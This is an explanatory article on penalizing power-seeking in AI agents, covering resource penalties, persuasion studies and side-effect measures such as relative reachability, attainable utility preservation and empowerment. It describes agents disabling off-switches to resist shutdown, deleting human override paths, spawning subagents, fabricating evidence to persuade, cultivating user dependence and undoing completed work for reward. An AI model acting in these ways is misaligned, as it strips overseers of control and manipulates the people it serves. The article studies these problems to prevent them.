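# Can general measures of power catch the influence that resource penalties miss?

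## What a list of penalized resources can miss

In AI safety, a power penalty is a term in an AI agent's objective that discourages the agent from gaining more control over its surroundings than its task requires. The worry is that an agent with a harmless goal may still collect money, access and influence, because they help with almost any goal. The simplest version, a resource penalty, lowers the agent's score when it gains items on a fixed list, such as money, computing time or access rights. Researchers have also proposed general power measures, which estimate how much an agent can bring about without listing any resources. Much of the interest in these measures comes from a suspicion that an agent penalized for some forms of influence may drift towards forms that nobody listed.

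### The agent and its objective

Work on power penalties mostly uses terms from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. The program, called the agent, acts repeatedly on an environment. At each step, the environment is in some state. The agent takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number that scores the step. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. Training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more reward.

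For example, a coding agent might have to repair a company's failing test suite, the automatic checks that engineers run before they release software. The state includes the code, the test results, the messages so far and the agent's permissions. The actions include editing a file, running the tests, asking for a password and writing to a colleague. The agent can also do nothing for a step, which is called a no-op. Many power measures compare what happens after an action with what would have happened after a no-op.

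Later rewards usually count for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.95, a reward ten steps away counts for about 0.6 of its face value, and the agent in effect looks some 1/(1 − γ) = 20 steps ahead. The Q-value of an action combines all this: it is the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. In symbols,

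Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[max Q(s′, a′)],

where R(s, a) is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, E averages over the states that might follow, and the maximum runs over the next actions a′. Asking for a password may earn nothing now and still have a high Q-value, because the password makes later rewards easier to reach. Nobody has to reward influence for an agent to learn to acquire it.

### What the penalty charges for

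Suppose the company charges its coding agent for three things: new credentials (the passwords and keys that open other systems), computing time and spending. Write nᵢ(s) for the running count of item i in state s, wᵢ for the price of one unit, and λ for the penalty weight, which sets how much the whole penalty counts against task reward. The agent then trains on

R′ = R(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ wᵢ · max(0, nᵢ(s′) − nᵢ(s)).

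The maximum with zero means that only gains are penalized. If a working test suite is worth 10 points, λ is 2, and the weights are 1 per credential, 0.1 per hour and 0.01 per dollar, then a repair that takes one new credential, five hours and 20 dollars incurs a penalty of 2 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.2) = 3.4 points, leaving a net score of 6.6.

This arrangement has several advantages. The company's billing and access logs already hold the counts, so computing the penalty takes a few subtractions per step and needs no model of what the agent might do in future. Anyone can read the list and dispute the size of a penalty. An auditor can trace each penalty to a line in a log and recompute it. The penalty also directly discourages the agent from requesting listed resources it can manage without, such as a second credential.

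The trouble lies in what the three counters leave out. The coding agent's influence can grow in at least five ways that add nothing to its charge:

1. It gains an unlisted asset. The agent rewrites the build process, the steps that turn source code into a running program, and the only accurate account of the new steps sits in its own notes. Every release now has to go through it.
2. A program it starts holds the power. The agent sets up a scheduled job that repairs and merges code under an existing company account. The job is a subagent, a program that the first agent builds or starts and that then acts for itself (a device that may also defeat general power measures). The job's permissions never enter the agent's own count.
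3. It changes what people believe. The agent's status reports convince the engineering manager that the old testing tool is unsafe, and the manager's next decisions follow from that.
4. Colleagues come to depend on it. Engineers forward failing tests to the agent instead of reading them, and after some months they can no longer diagnose one unaided.
5. Other people lose options. The repair deletes the manual release path that engineers could have used to overrule the agent. The agent has gained no new ability, but fewer people can stop it.

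Deleting the release path counts as a gain in influence because an agent's power often depends partly on whether others can stop it. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, points out that when agents want different things and will not defer to one another, one has the power to get an outcome only if the other lacks the power to prevent it. An agent can gain this kind of influence without scheming, since poor documentation is enough to make it the only one who knows how the build works.

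### An early attempt at a longer list

One response is to add social forms of power to the list. Pan and colleagues tried something close to this in 2023 with MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text adventure games in which an agent reads a scene and picks its next move from a menu. The games contain more than 572,000 scenarios, with labels for several kinds of conduct. According to *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark treats power as the ability to influence the state of the world and counts it in four forms: physical energy in watts, money, influence on others' well-being, and social influence. An agent's power score is the sum of all four over every scene of a playthrough, averaged over several playthroughs.

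According to the survey *AI Deception* (2023), Pan and colleagues found that agents trained on reward without any ethical guardrails were the best at reaching their goals and also behaved unethically most often. To counter this, they built what they called an artificial conscience. A language model scores each available action for immorality, harm to other characters' well-being and power-seeking, and training subtracts a fixed amount from the Q-value of any action whose score passes a threshold. This is a resource penalty applied at a slightly different point, and it uses a classifier instead of the company's billing log to decide what to penalize.

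Mujtaba and colleagues re-ran both kinds of agent on ten of the games. The agent trained on reward alone collected 29.7 percent of the available points and had a power score of 164, on a scale where random play scores 100. The agent with the artificial conscience collected 27.7 percent of the points and had a power score of 106, so the penalty removed about nine tenths of the excess power over random play and reduced points by roughly 7 percent. When Mujtaba and colleagues gave classifiers for the unwanted conduct half the weight in the trained agent's choices, power fell to 96, but points fell to 15.6 percent, not far above the 12 percent that random play earns. These averages are rough because results varied widely between games. For example, the reward-only agent's money score averaged 151 with a standard deviation of 144.

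Putting social influence on the list improves on counting only money. But the label records how much direct influence the player exerts on other characters in a scene, and how many of them it affects. It doesn't obviously cover the influence that comes from being the only one who knows a build process, or from a habit of deference that takes months to form.

### Influence that costs nothing on the list

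Persuasion is the easiest of the five gaps to study in isolation, because researchers can train a language model to do nothing else. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, to persuade a second language model of a claim. The listener gives its position on a seven-point scale from strong opposition to strong support, and the reward is how far that position moves towards the claim. Training raised the average gain over three rounds of argument from 0.21 points to 0.38. Some of the skill carried over to listeners not used in training. The gain rose from 1.34 to as much as 1.67 with Mistral-7B, but only from 0.80 to 0.87 with Qwen2.5-7B. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) then varied how the simulated listeners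 weigh evidence. Three small open models trained on this mix of listeners were more persuasive than GPT-5-mini, a much stronger model.

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained models to persuade a juror in a simulated courtroom. The model being trained plays the prosecutor in historical cases from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, and works from a fixed set of evidence. Another model plays the juror and reports a probability of conviction after each of three turns. The reward is the rise in that probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. Against a stubborn juror who starts at 0.1, the average rise before training was 0.49 for a model with 4 billion parameters and 0.37 for one with 8 billion. After 100 training steps, both reached 0.86 out of a possible 0.9. Much of the persuasion relied on invented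 evidence, which increased from about one piece per game before training to more than six afterwards.

Language models may be unusually easy to persuade as jurors. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested persuasion on 76,977 British adults, who discussed political issues with one of 19 models. To make the models more persuasive, they trained a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest prediction. This increased opinion change by an average of 2.3 percentage points for open models. It raised the small Llama-3.1-8B from about 6 points to about 9, level with a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models, which already persuaded well, gained only about 0.6 points. The open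 models also became slightly less accurate.

Effects of this size can still matter. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested models that were told to persuade but not specially trained to. The models beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points. They also raised donations to a charity by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. One conversation therefore has little lasting influence, but a coding agent that reports to the same manager every morning has many chances to persuade them.

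The company's counters would register almost none of this. Drafting twelve replies to send one does use extra computing time, but a model that learned persuasion through reinforcement learning uses no such extra time, because the skill is already in its policy when the penalties start. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2026 that the AI lost its lead over debaters who had practised against it once it was held to human message length and writing speed. Volume of text was the closest thing they found to a resource that a penalty could target. A cap on words might therefore help, though it would be an odd restriction for an agent whose job is to write code and explain it.

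Dependence can grow through talk alone as well. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models an adviser that can only send messages to a person. A fraction ε of the person's behaviour follows the advice, and it changes from round to round:

next ε = (1 − δ) · ε + η · (1 − ε).

Here η is how strongly a message builds reliance and δ is how fast reliance fades. The adviser's reward is the user's approval, which rises with ε because users who already defer to the adviser question it less. A message that builds reliance is slightly less useful, so it lowers approval now but raises it in every later round. Oberman calls this the adviser's "analogue of resource acquisition".

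In the worked example, such a message lowers the reward by 0.1. For a user who starts with no reliance, it also adds 0.01 to approval in each later round, with a discount factor of γ = 0.95 and no fading of reliance. If the session lasts 15 rounds, the discounted gain over the 14 rounds after the opening message is 0.097, which is less than the 0.1 lost. A sixteenth round raises the gain to 0.102, making it better policy to cultivate dependence. Oberman calls the reliance equation a deliberate caricature, and nobody has measured these parameters in an office. Still, the incentive requires only a reward for approval and a long enough relationship.

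### Whether penalties push influence elsewhere

These studies show that agents can gain influence without gaining listed resources. They do not show whether a resource penalty causes displacement, in which agents shift from seeking penalized forms of influence to seeking forms the penalty does not count. A direct test would train the same agent with and without a resource penalty and check whether it gained more unlisted influence with the penalty, but none of these studies did this.

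Wei and colleagues came closest to testing this when they trained their prosecutor model to manipulate less. They subtracted 0.3 from its reward for each of 11 listed strategies that a judge model found in a game, including false information, threats and creating dependency. This penalty has the same form as a resource penalty. After 200 steps, use of the listed strategies had fallen by 57 percent in the smaller model and 55 percent in the larger, while persuasiveness still improved by about a quarter. But the same judge used the same list to set the penalty and to measure the final result. If the prosecutor had switched to manipulation outside the list, the count would have been just as low. Wei and colleagues do not claim that their list is exhaustive.

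Results from the MACHIAVELLI games are suggestive but hard to interpret. Across the agents that Mujtaba and colleagues steered, scores for power, killing and harm tended to move in the opposite direction to scores for deception and spying. This looks like displacement, but Mujtaba and colleagues attribute it to the games, whose menus often present a lie as the milder alternative to violence. Under the artificial conscience, deception and spying fell together with power, but the conscience also penalized immoral acts, including these two.

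Displacement is therefore a prediction, supported mainly by arithmetic. The repair that needs a credential nets 6.6 points. If the agent can instead persuade a colleague who already holds that credential to run the necessary commands whenever it asks, the repair nets 8.6, because the hours and dollars stay the same but the penalty for the credential disappears. Without a penalty, the two routes tie at 10. With it, the route through the colleague wins as long as the detour reduces task reward by less than 2 points, and a higher λ widens that margin. The prediction requires a substitute that helps with the task and training that finds it. Wei and colleagues' prosecutor suggests that training is good at finding such substitutes.

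A more general reason to expect displacement is instrumental convergence, the thesis that power is useful for many different goals. A resource penalty discourages the use of some kinds of power and leaves the others as useful as before. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that usefulness is not enough to predict a catastrophe, because an agent may find power useful and still refuse to disempower humanity for it, just as a person who could use more money may also care about fairness and the law. But displacement requires far less than a willingness to disempower humanity. An agent with fairly decent values might regularly lean on a helpful colleague, since doing so doesn't obviously harm anyone.

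As the objection implies, the prediction would fail for an agent with a general reluctance to accumulate influence, because it would not look for substitutes for the penalized resources. *Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar in a simulated community of 25 language-model agents, where prompts that played down power as a value were associated with less betrayal and deception. Those prompts changed what the agents valued, whereas a resource penalty only makes certain things less rewarding to acquire. To find out whether an actual penalty works more like a change in values or only discourages acquiring the listed items, an experimenter needs a measure of influence that does not start from a list, since a count of named items would miss a shift to unnamed ones, just as the penalty does.

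## Measuring power by what an agent can still attain

One way to measure influence without a list is to estimate how well the agent could pursue goals other than its own. A coding agent with an extra password could do better at many jobs nobody has given it, and one that has wiped a server could do worse at many. Relative reachability (2018) and attainable utility preservation (AUP, 2019) both quantify this.

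Both came out of research on side effects. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher who worked on relative reachability, described a side effect as an impact on the environment that the agent's objective does not require. In the standard example, a robot crosses a room by the shortest path and breaks a vase on the way. A designer could penalize broken vases, but would then have to list everything else the robot might harm, such as lamps or the cat. Resource penalties have the same problem. Counting options makes such a list unnecessary. A measure that detects a broken vase because it removes options might also detect a new password, which adds them, if the measure counts gains as well as losses.

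### Counting the states within reach

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, start from how quickly an agent can get from one state to another. They define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = max E[γᵣᴺ],

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, γᵣ is a discount factor, and the maximum runs over all policies. If the agent is already in y, the reachability is 1. If it needs two steps and γᵣ is 0.9, the reachability is 0.81, and if it can never get there, the reachability is 0. Setting γᵣ to 1 gives the undiscounted version, in which only the chance of ever arriving matters and the time it takes does not.

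The simplest penalty built on this would be 1 − R(s; b), where s is the current state and b is the baseline state the designer compares it with. Krakovna and colleagues call this unreachability. Its serious fault is that a single irreversible action raises the penalty to its maximum, so further damage adds nothing to it. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) later gave the example of an agent that has to break eggs to make an omelette and would receive no greater penalty for also setting the kitchen on fire.

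Relative reachability looks at every state instead of one. It is the average, over all states y, of the loss in reachability against the baseline:

d(s; b) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(0, R(b; y) − R(s; y)),

where |S| is the number of states and the sum runs over all of them.

Suppose that the company from the previous section can release software by an automatic path or a manual one. The release system has four states: both paths work, only the automatic one works, only the manual one works, or neither does. The agent can delete a path in one step and cannot restore it. In the baseline both paths work, and with γᵣ = 0.9 the reachabilities of the four states are 1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.81. After the agent deletes the manual path, they are 0, 1, 0 and 0.9. The states where both paths work and where only the manual one works have become unreachable, with losses of 1 and 0.9. The other two states are slightly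 easier to reach, but gains don't reduce the penalty. The penalty is the average loss across the four states, 1.9/4 = 0.475.

Deleting both paths would raise the penalty to 2.8/4 = 0.7, whereas unreachability would be 1 in either case. If a backup lets the agent restore the manual path in two steps, the penalty for deleting that path drops to about 0.09, because the agent can still reach the lost states, though more slowly.

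So relative reachability registers the deleted release path, which the company's three counters missed, but it registers nothing when the agent only gains options. A new credential makes many states easier to reach and none harder, and max(0, ·) sets each gain to zero. As it stands, relative reachability measures only lost options, so a designer who wants to discourage the accumulation of power needs something more.

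### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. Their starting point was that designers often specify the wrong reward and correct it later, which is no use if the agent has by then made the right goal unattainable. Nobody can write the right goal down in advance. The designer therefore supplies a set of auxiliary goals, reward functions that the agent does not pursue, and penalizes the agent for changing how well it could pursue them. With Qᵢ for the Q-value under auxiliary goal i, the penalty for taking action a in state s is

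Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op)|.

The units of a reward function are arbitrary, so the size of this sum means little by itself. Turner and colleagues divide it by the agent's total ability to pursue the auxiliary goals after doing nothing,

Scale(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, no-op),

which has to be positive. Multiplying every auxiliary reward by ten then changes nothing, since the penalty and the scale grow together. The agent trains on

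R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s).

Suppose the coding agent has three auxiliary goals: keeping the test server running, migrating the database and publishing the documentation. After a no-op, their Q-values are 10, 8 and 12. If the agent instead asks for the database password, they are 10, 11 and 12. The penalty is |10 − 10| + |11 − 8| + |12 − 12| = 3 and the scale is 10 + 8 + 12 = 30. With λ = 0.67, this reduces the reward by 0.67 × 3/30 = 0.067, so an action worth 1 point of task reward would yield 0.933.

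The agent is penalized because it has become better at migrating the database, so the designer didn't have to put passwords on a list. In principle, the penalty would be the same if a helpful colleague had agreed to run the commands instead, provided that the agent's Q-values reflect what the colleague would do. Gains and losses also cannot cancel out, so an action that raised the first value by 3 and lowered the third by 3 would have a penalty of 6.

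In their 2019 experiments, Turner and colleagues chose the auxiliary goals at random, giving every state a reward between 0 and 1, and the agents still behaved cautiously. Turner, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, later said on the AXRP podcast that he had no formal explanation at the time. The informal explanation was that an agent's abilities to pursue different goals are correlated. An agent that has been destroyed cannot pursue any goal, and a faster agent can pursue most goals better.

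Turner and colleagues describe relative reachability as a special case of AUP. Both measures fit a formula that Krakovna and colleagues call a value difference,

d(s; b) = Σ wₓ · f(Vₓ(b) − Vₓ(s)),

in which Vₓ(s) is the best the agent can do at goal x from state s, wₓ is a weight, and f converts a difference into a penalty. If the designer sets one auxiliary goal per state, and each pays 1 for reaching that state and nothing otherwise, then Vₓ(s) is just the discounted reachability of the state. This requires that the agent can collect the reward only once per episode (an episode is one run of the task from start to finish). Otherwise it could return to the state for more, and the value would exceed 1.

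The match is still not exact, because relative reachability uses max(0, ·) for f, which counts only decreases, while AUP uses the absolute value. *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field by Naiff and Goel (2023), sets out the two measures in the same way. It is therefore safest to describe relative reachability as AUP with one goal per state and a different f. Either measure can use the other's f or baseline.

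The two methods differ more in how much computation they need. Exact relative reachability needs a value for every pair of states, which is impractical in all but very small environments. AUP needs one set of Q-values for each auxiliary goal, however many states there are, and Turner and colleagues have since applied it to larger environments. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on the AUP formula. It keeps the comparison with a set of auxiliary measures but allows any scoring function in place of Q-values, and it replaces the fixed λ with one that adjusts during use.

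### Choosing what to compare with

A penalty on change needs a baseline, and most of the odd behaviour that these measures can cause comes from choosing it badly.

The obvious baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when someone switched the agent on. This works if only the agent changes things. In an office, though, colleagues archive old projects and delete files, which makes some states harder to reach than they were at the start. The measure penalizes the agent for these changes as if it had made them, so the agent has an incentive to stop people from making them. That is a serious fault in a measure meant to limit power over other people. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference and illustrate it with a conveyor-belt restaurant, where a dish of sushi travels towards a customer who will eat it. Once the customer has eaten it, the agent can no longer reach any state that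 contains the sushi, so an agent with a starting-state baseline takes the dish off the belt.

In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues proposed a test for interference. The designer removes the task reward, so the agent responds only to the penalty. If doing nothing is then no longer the best policy, the penalty contains an incentive to interfere. They applied the test to a method that is closely related to relative reachability and rewards the agent for remaining able to carry out future tasks. The agent took the sushi away in every episode without a suitable baseline and in none with one. They also proved that the corrected version passes in any deterministic world, where the same action always has the same result. The problem is harder when outcomes depend on chance. If a person walking through a room knocks over a vase one time in ten, the agent should leave the vase alone in the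 nine cases and not save it in the tenth, but an average over all ten cases doesn't match either outcome.

The inaction baseline compares the world with the state it would be in by now if the agent had done nothing since the start. This removes the incentive to interfere in the sushi restaurant, because the customer eats the sushi in that state too and the agent isn't penalized for letting it happen. But the baseline fails when the task is to prevent something. Suppose the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls off the end and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase is a deviation from the baseline. The agent is penalized for that deviation at every step after the rescue but rewarded only once, so its best plan is to rescue the vase, collect the reward and put the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues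 call this offsetting. A coding agent with the same incentive would repair the test suite, collect the reward and then restore the bug.

Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent this. It compares acting with not acting at the present step, starting from the agent's current state, which is the comparison with Qᵢ(s, no-op) in the AUP formula. After the rescue, the intact vase is part of the current state, so leaving it alone incurs no penalty. The agent is penalized for each change only once, at the step where it makes the change.

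Both inaction baselines assume that doing nothing is harmless, or at least meaningful. For a car on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the agent driving it would then receive no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats, since the crash in the baseline would have ruined them anyway. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, regard designing a safe default for such tasks as an open problem. A coding agent halfway through a database migration has much the same problem, because stopping there may be the most damaging thing it can do.

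Lindner and colleagues raise a second difficulty, which gets worse as agents improve. In a world that is sensitive to small disturbances, almost any action leads to a future very different from the baseline. An agent that predicts well can foresee this, so every action looks like a large change. A high λ then stops the agent from acting at all, while a low λ no longer separates real damage from ordinary change.

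### Penalizing losses or any change

AUP penalizes an agent for gains in its ability to achieve goals as well as for losses, even though gains do no harm if the aim is only to avoid broken vases. Turner and colleagues chose the absolute value of the change because an agent can gain ability by disabling its off-switch, which a penalty on losses alone would miss.

Suppose the staff are about to shut down the coding agent. If it does nothing, its auxiliary values fall to 1, 1 and 1, since it will soon be unable to pursue anything. If it blocks the shutdown, they stay at 10, 8 and 12. None of these is lower than under the no-op, so penalizing only decreases would let the agent resist with no penalty. Penalizing absolute differences instead gives 9 + 7 + 11 = 27. The scale is only 3, because the agent can attain so little under the no-op. Dividing by the scale and multiplying by λ = 0.67 gives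 a scaled penalty of about 6 points, some ninety times the one for the password.

Krakovna and colleagues found the same difference in a small simulated world where the agent can disable a switch that would otherwise end the episode before it reaches its goal. With the inaction baseline, the agent disabled the switch when relative reachability or attainable utility penalized only decreases, but left it alone when they penalized any change. The choice of f therefore matters here, because a measure has to count increases to capture power as well as damage.

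Turner said on AXRP that some versions of AUP help a good deal in getting an agent to accept the off-switch. Turner added that AUP does little to stop an agent from manipulating people into not wanting to use the switch, except to the extent that it keeps the agent from gaining power in the first place.

Penalizing every change can discourage an agent from making the many changes people want. Krakovna and colleagues note that it can do so more than a penalty on decreases would. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent in a chemical plant that finds a way to remove carbon dioxide from the air at no cost. An impact penalty discourages the agent from doing this, even though it should.

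They use the same plant to show that the size of an effect is a poor guide to its harm. If the penalty depends on the mass of waste, the agent will prefer a reaction that releases a little poison to one that releases a lot of oxygen, and no value of λ corrects this. A designer can give more weight to the goals or states that people care about. This puts human preferences back into a measure that was attractive because it needed none, but Krakovna told AXRP that a useful measure probably cannot avoid doing so.

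### Effects that arrive late

The stepwise baseline covers only one step, so it can miss delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later. After that, the vase would break even if the agent did nothing more, so the baseline includes the broken vase and the agent is never penalized for it.

Q-values cover more than one step ahead, but they can still hide the effect. Suppose the staff will switch the agent off unless it disables the off-switch within its first two steps, and that the only auxiliary goal pays 1 for every step in which the agent is running. The Q-value of doing nothing at the first step is calculated as if the agent will then act optimally for this goal, which means disabling the switch at the second step. Waiting therefore scores almost as well as disabling the switch at once. Turner and colleagues put the difference, and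 so the penalty, at 1. A comparison with actual shutdown would give 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at the discount factor of γ = 0.996 that they used in their experiments.

To make that comparison, the agent needs a model of its environment and two rollouts, which are simulated runs several steps into the future. In one rollout it takes the action and then does nothing, and in the other it does nothing throughout. It then compares the auxiliary values at the end of each. In the off-switch case, the agent is still working at the end of one rollout and shut off at the end of the other.

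Turner and colleagues compare the runs at a single later step, which misses whatever happens after it. In the 2019 revision of their paper, Krakovna and colleagues average over the whole rollout, giving the step k steps ahead a weight of (1 − γ)γᵏ. If an action causes an option worth V to be lost two steps later, the averaged value falls by γ²V, which is 0.81V at γ = 0.9, compared with V for an immediate loss.

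Rollouts work poorly for effects that the agent should undo. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues (2020), an agent has to open the front door to go to the shop, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The rollout for opening the door assumes that the agent does nothing afterwards, so the agent is penalized for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door, whether or not it was going to close it. Once the door is open, the stepwise baseline includes the broken vase, so the agent gets no penalty for walking away. Closing the door might even add a penalty, as Turner observed on AXRP, because it changes the auxiliary values again. Lindner and colleagues compare the rollout to judging a jump without letting the agent plan its landing.

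*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, posting on LessWrong as Vika, 2020) makes the same point with the example of a moving car. If the agent does nothing, the car runs a red light and hits a pedestrian. The agent already received the penalty for that outcome when it accelerated, so it has no further reason to brake.

For the coding agent, this means a penalty for giving up power it no longer needs. Once it has the password, its auxiliary values are 10, 11 and 12, and a no-op leaves them there, so keeping the password incurs no penalty. If the agent returns the password after finishing the repair, the second value goes back to 8. The penalty is again 3 and the scale is now 33, so the agent loses 0.061. Under the older inaction baseline, it would be penalized at every step until it returned the password, which is much closer to what the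 company wants. But the same baseline would also penalize it at every step for the repaired test suite.

Whether an agent should reverse an effect depends on whether the effect was the goal of the task or only a means to it, and neither baseline contains that information. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues recommended returning to the inaction baseline and using the task reward to prevent the bad kind of offsetting. The agent would earn reward for every step in which the vase is intact, instead of once for the rescue, so it would lose reward by breaking the vase.

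Lindner and colleagues are not convinced. A reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its work may also be large enough to make it ignore the side effects of preserving that work, and many tasks have no finished state to reward. An agent that keeps receiving reward after the job is done also has a new reason to avoid being shut down, which works against the purpose of a power penalty.

As a compromise, Vika suggests restarting the inaction baseline each time the agent receives a task reward, if such rewards are rare and mark real progress. The coding agent would then have a reason to return the password before the tests passed, but not afterwards, because the new baseline would include its having the password. Another compromise, from Naiff and Goel, would allow offsetting within a short window, because reversing a recent change is often harmless or useful, while reversing an old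 one can hurt people who have since made plans around it. Krakovna told AXRP in 2021 that the stepwise baseline no longer seemed the right choice, but she had no good answer for what should replace it.

### The gridworld experiments of 2019

Turner and colleagues tested these choices in gridworlds, simulated boards of a few squares on which an agent can move up, down, left or right, or do nothing. The experiments are now mainly of historical interest, but they remain the clearest comparison of the design choices one at a time. In four of the five worlds the agent earned 1 point for reaching a goal square, and in the other it earned the point for rescuing a vase. Each world also contained a temptation, which cost 2 points on a score that the agent could not see:

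- Options: the shortest path pushes a crate into a corner, from which nobody can retrieve it.
- Damage: the shortest path runs into a person who is pacing back and forth.
- Correction: the agent will be switched off after two steps unless it disables the off-switch.
- Offset: the agent can put the rescued vase back on the conveyor belt.
- Interference: the agent can stop a pallet that is on its way to a person.

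By default, the agents had 30 random auxiliary goals, a discount factor of 0.996 and a λ of 0.67. One agent, model-free AUP, learned its Q-values by trial and error over 6,000 episodes and used only the one-step comparison. The full version of AUP used the same Q-values but also had a perfect model of the world, which it used to plan nine steps ahead and compute rollouts. The other AUP agents were ablations, copies of the full version that each had one design choice changed.

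| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Model-free AUP | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, decreases only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
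| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

Most of the failures are what the arguments about baselines and decreases would lead us to expect. The agent with the starting-state baseline stopped the pallet, the one with the inaction baseline put the vase back, and the one penalized only for decreases disabled the off-switch. Relative reachability failed twice because Turner and colleagues ran it in its original form, with the inaction baseline and a penalty on decreases only. They expected it to pass all five tests with their own choices of baseline and f, and Turner states outright in the doctoral thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that it would. The table therefore provides evidence about baselines and f, but little about whether counting goals works better than counting states.

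The revised paper by Krakovna and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They tested every combination of three baselines and three measures (unreachability, relative reachability and attainable utility) in small worlds they built. In the main tests, relative reachability and attainable utility led to almost identical behavior. With either measure, the agent took the sushi off the belt when the baseline was the starting state, but not with the other two baselines. Unreachability failed with every baseline in the test where the agent has to push a box out of its way. The agent can push the box into a corner or, by a slightly longer route, to a place from which it can still be moved. It cannot get back to its starting position after either push, so both received the maximum penalty.

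The undiscounted version of relative reachability avoided the problem of the rescued vase even with the inaction baseline. This version does not penalize anything the agent can reverse. Taking a vase off a belt is reversible, so the agent incurred no penalty and had nothing to offset.

These results make the measures look somewhat better than they are. For each penalty in each world, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight penalty weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that did best on a hidden score of what the designer really wanted, which nobody has outside a toy world. The two groups also got different results in one case. Turner and colleagues' agent disabled the off-switch when penalized relative to the starting state, but Krakovna and colleagues' agent left it alone under every starting-state penalty they tried. Krakovna and colleagues suggest this was probably because disabling it was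 irreversible.

The most surprising result in *Conservative Agency* is that Turner and colleagues needed only five random auxiliary goals. If the ability to pursue one goal were unrelated to the ability to pursue another, a designer would need an enormous number of random goals before one happened to involve the crate. The result is less remarkable than it sounds because the world has only a few squares, so a crate in a corner or an early end to the episode affects nearly every goal one could draw. It doesn't show how many goals a designer would need for an office.

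Of the five tests, only Correction measures whether an agent will hold on to power when people try to take it away, and the basic formula failed it. Model-free AUP could not compute rollouts, so it penalized only the small one-step difference and disabled the switch. It left the switch alone only when λ was above 1. At that setting, however, it would never finish a task by reaching the goal, because finishing ends the episode, reduces every auxiliary value to zero and so incurs the full penalty of λ, which exceeds the reward of 1. Full AUP passed using a perfect simulator. A company can't simulate its engineers and servers that well, so a coding agent trained on the AUP formula would start out closer to the version that failed.

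## Measuring power as control over future states

Empowerment is defined without reference to what an agent might want, unlike relative reachability and AUP, which start from states it might want to reach or goals it might pursue. It is the largest amount of information, in bits, that an agent's actions can carry about future states. An agent has high empowerment when its choice of action makes a large and reliable difference to what happens next, and none when the same thing happens whatever it does.

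Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, introduced the measure to explain how organisms might tell good situations from bad ones without a separate rule for each. Their examples were the sugar around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's social status and the money in a person's bank account, all of which bring more options. A designer who wants to replace a list of penalized resources needs a similarly general measure. Counting the actions an agent can take isn't enough, because two actions can have the same result, and one action can have different results on different occasions. Klyubin and colleagues therefore used information theory, which Claude Shannon developed to study how messages are sent over unreliable lines.

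### From uncertainty to channel capacity

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. If a variable X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) · log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, four equally likely outcomes have 2 bits, and a certain outcome has 0. Mutual information is the average amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For an action A and a later state S,

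I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A),

where H(S | A) is the uncertainty about the state that remains once the action is known.

Suppose the coding agent restarts one of four servers, picked at random. An engineer who hasn't seen the command has 2 bits of uncertainty about which server restarted. Reading the command removes all of it, so the mutual information between the command and the server that restarted is 2 bits.

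Mutual information alone doesn't establish influence, because it is symmetric. If an agent posts a warning before every outage, its warnings carry information about outages even if it cannot cause or prevent them. To measure influence, someone has to set the agent's actions independently of the circumstances, as in an experiment, and see what follows. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) define the measure in this causal sense in an introduction also titled *Empowerment*.

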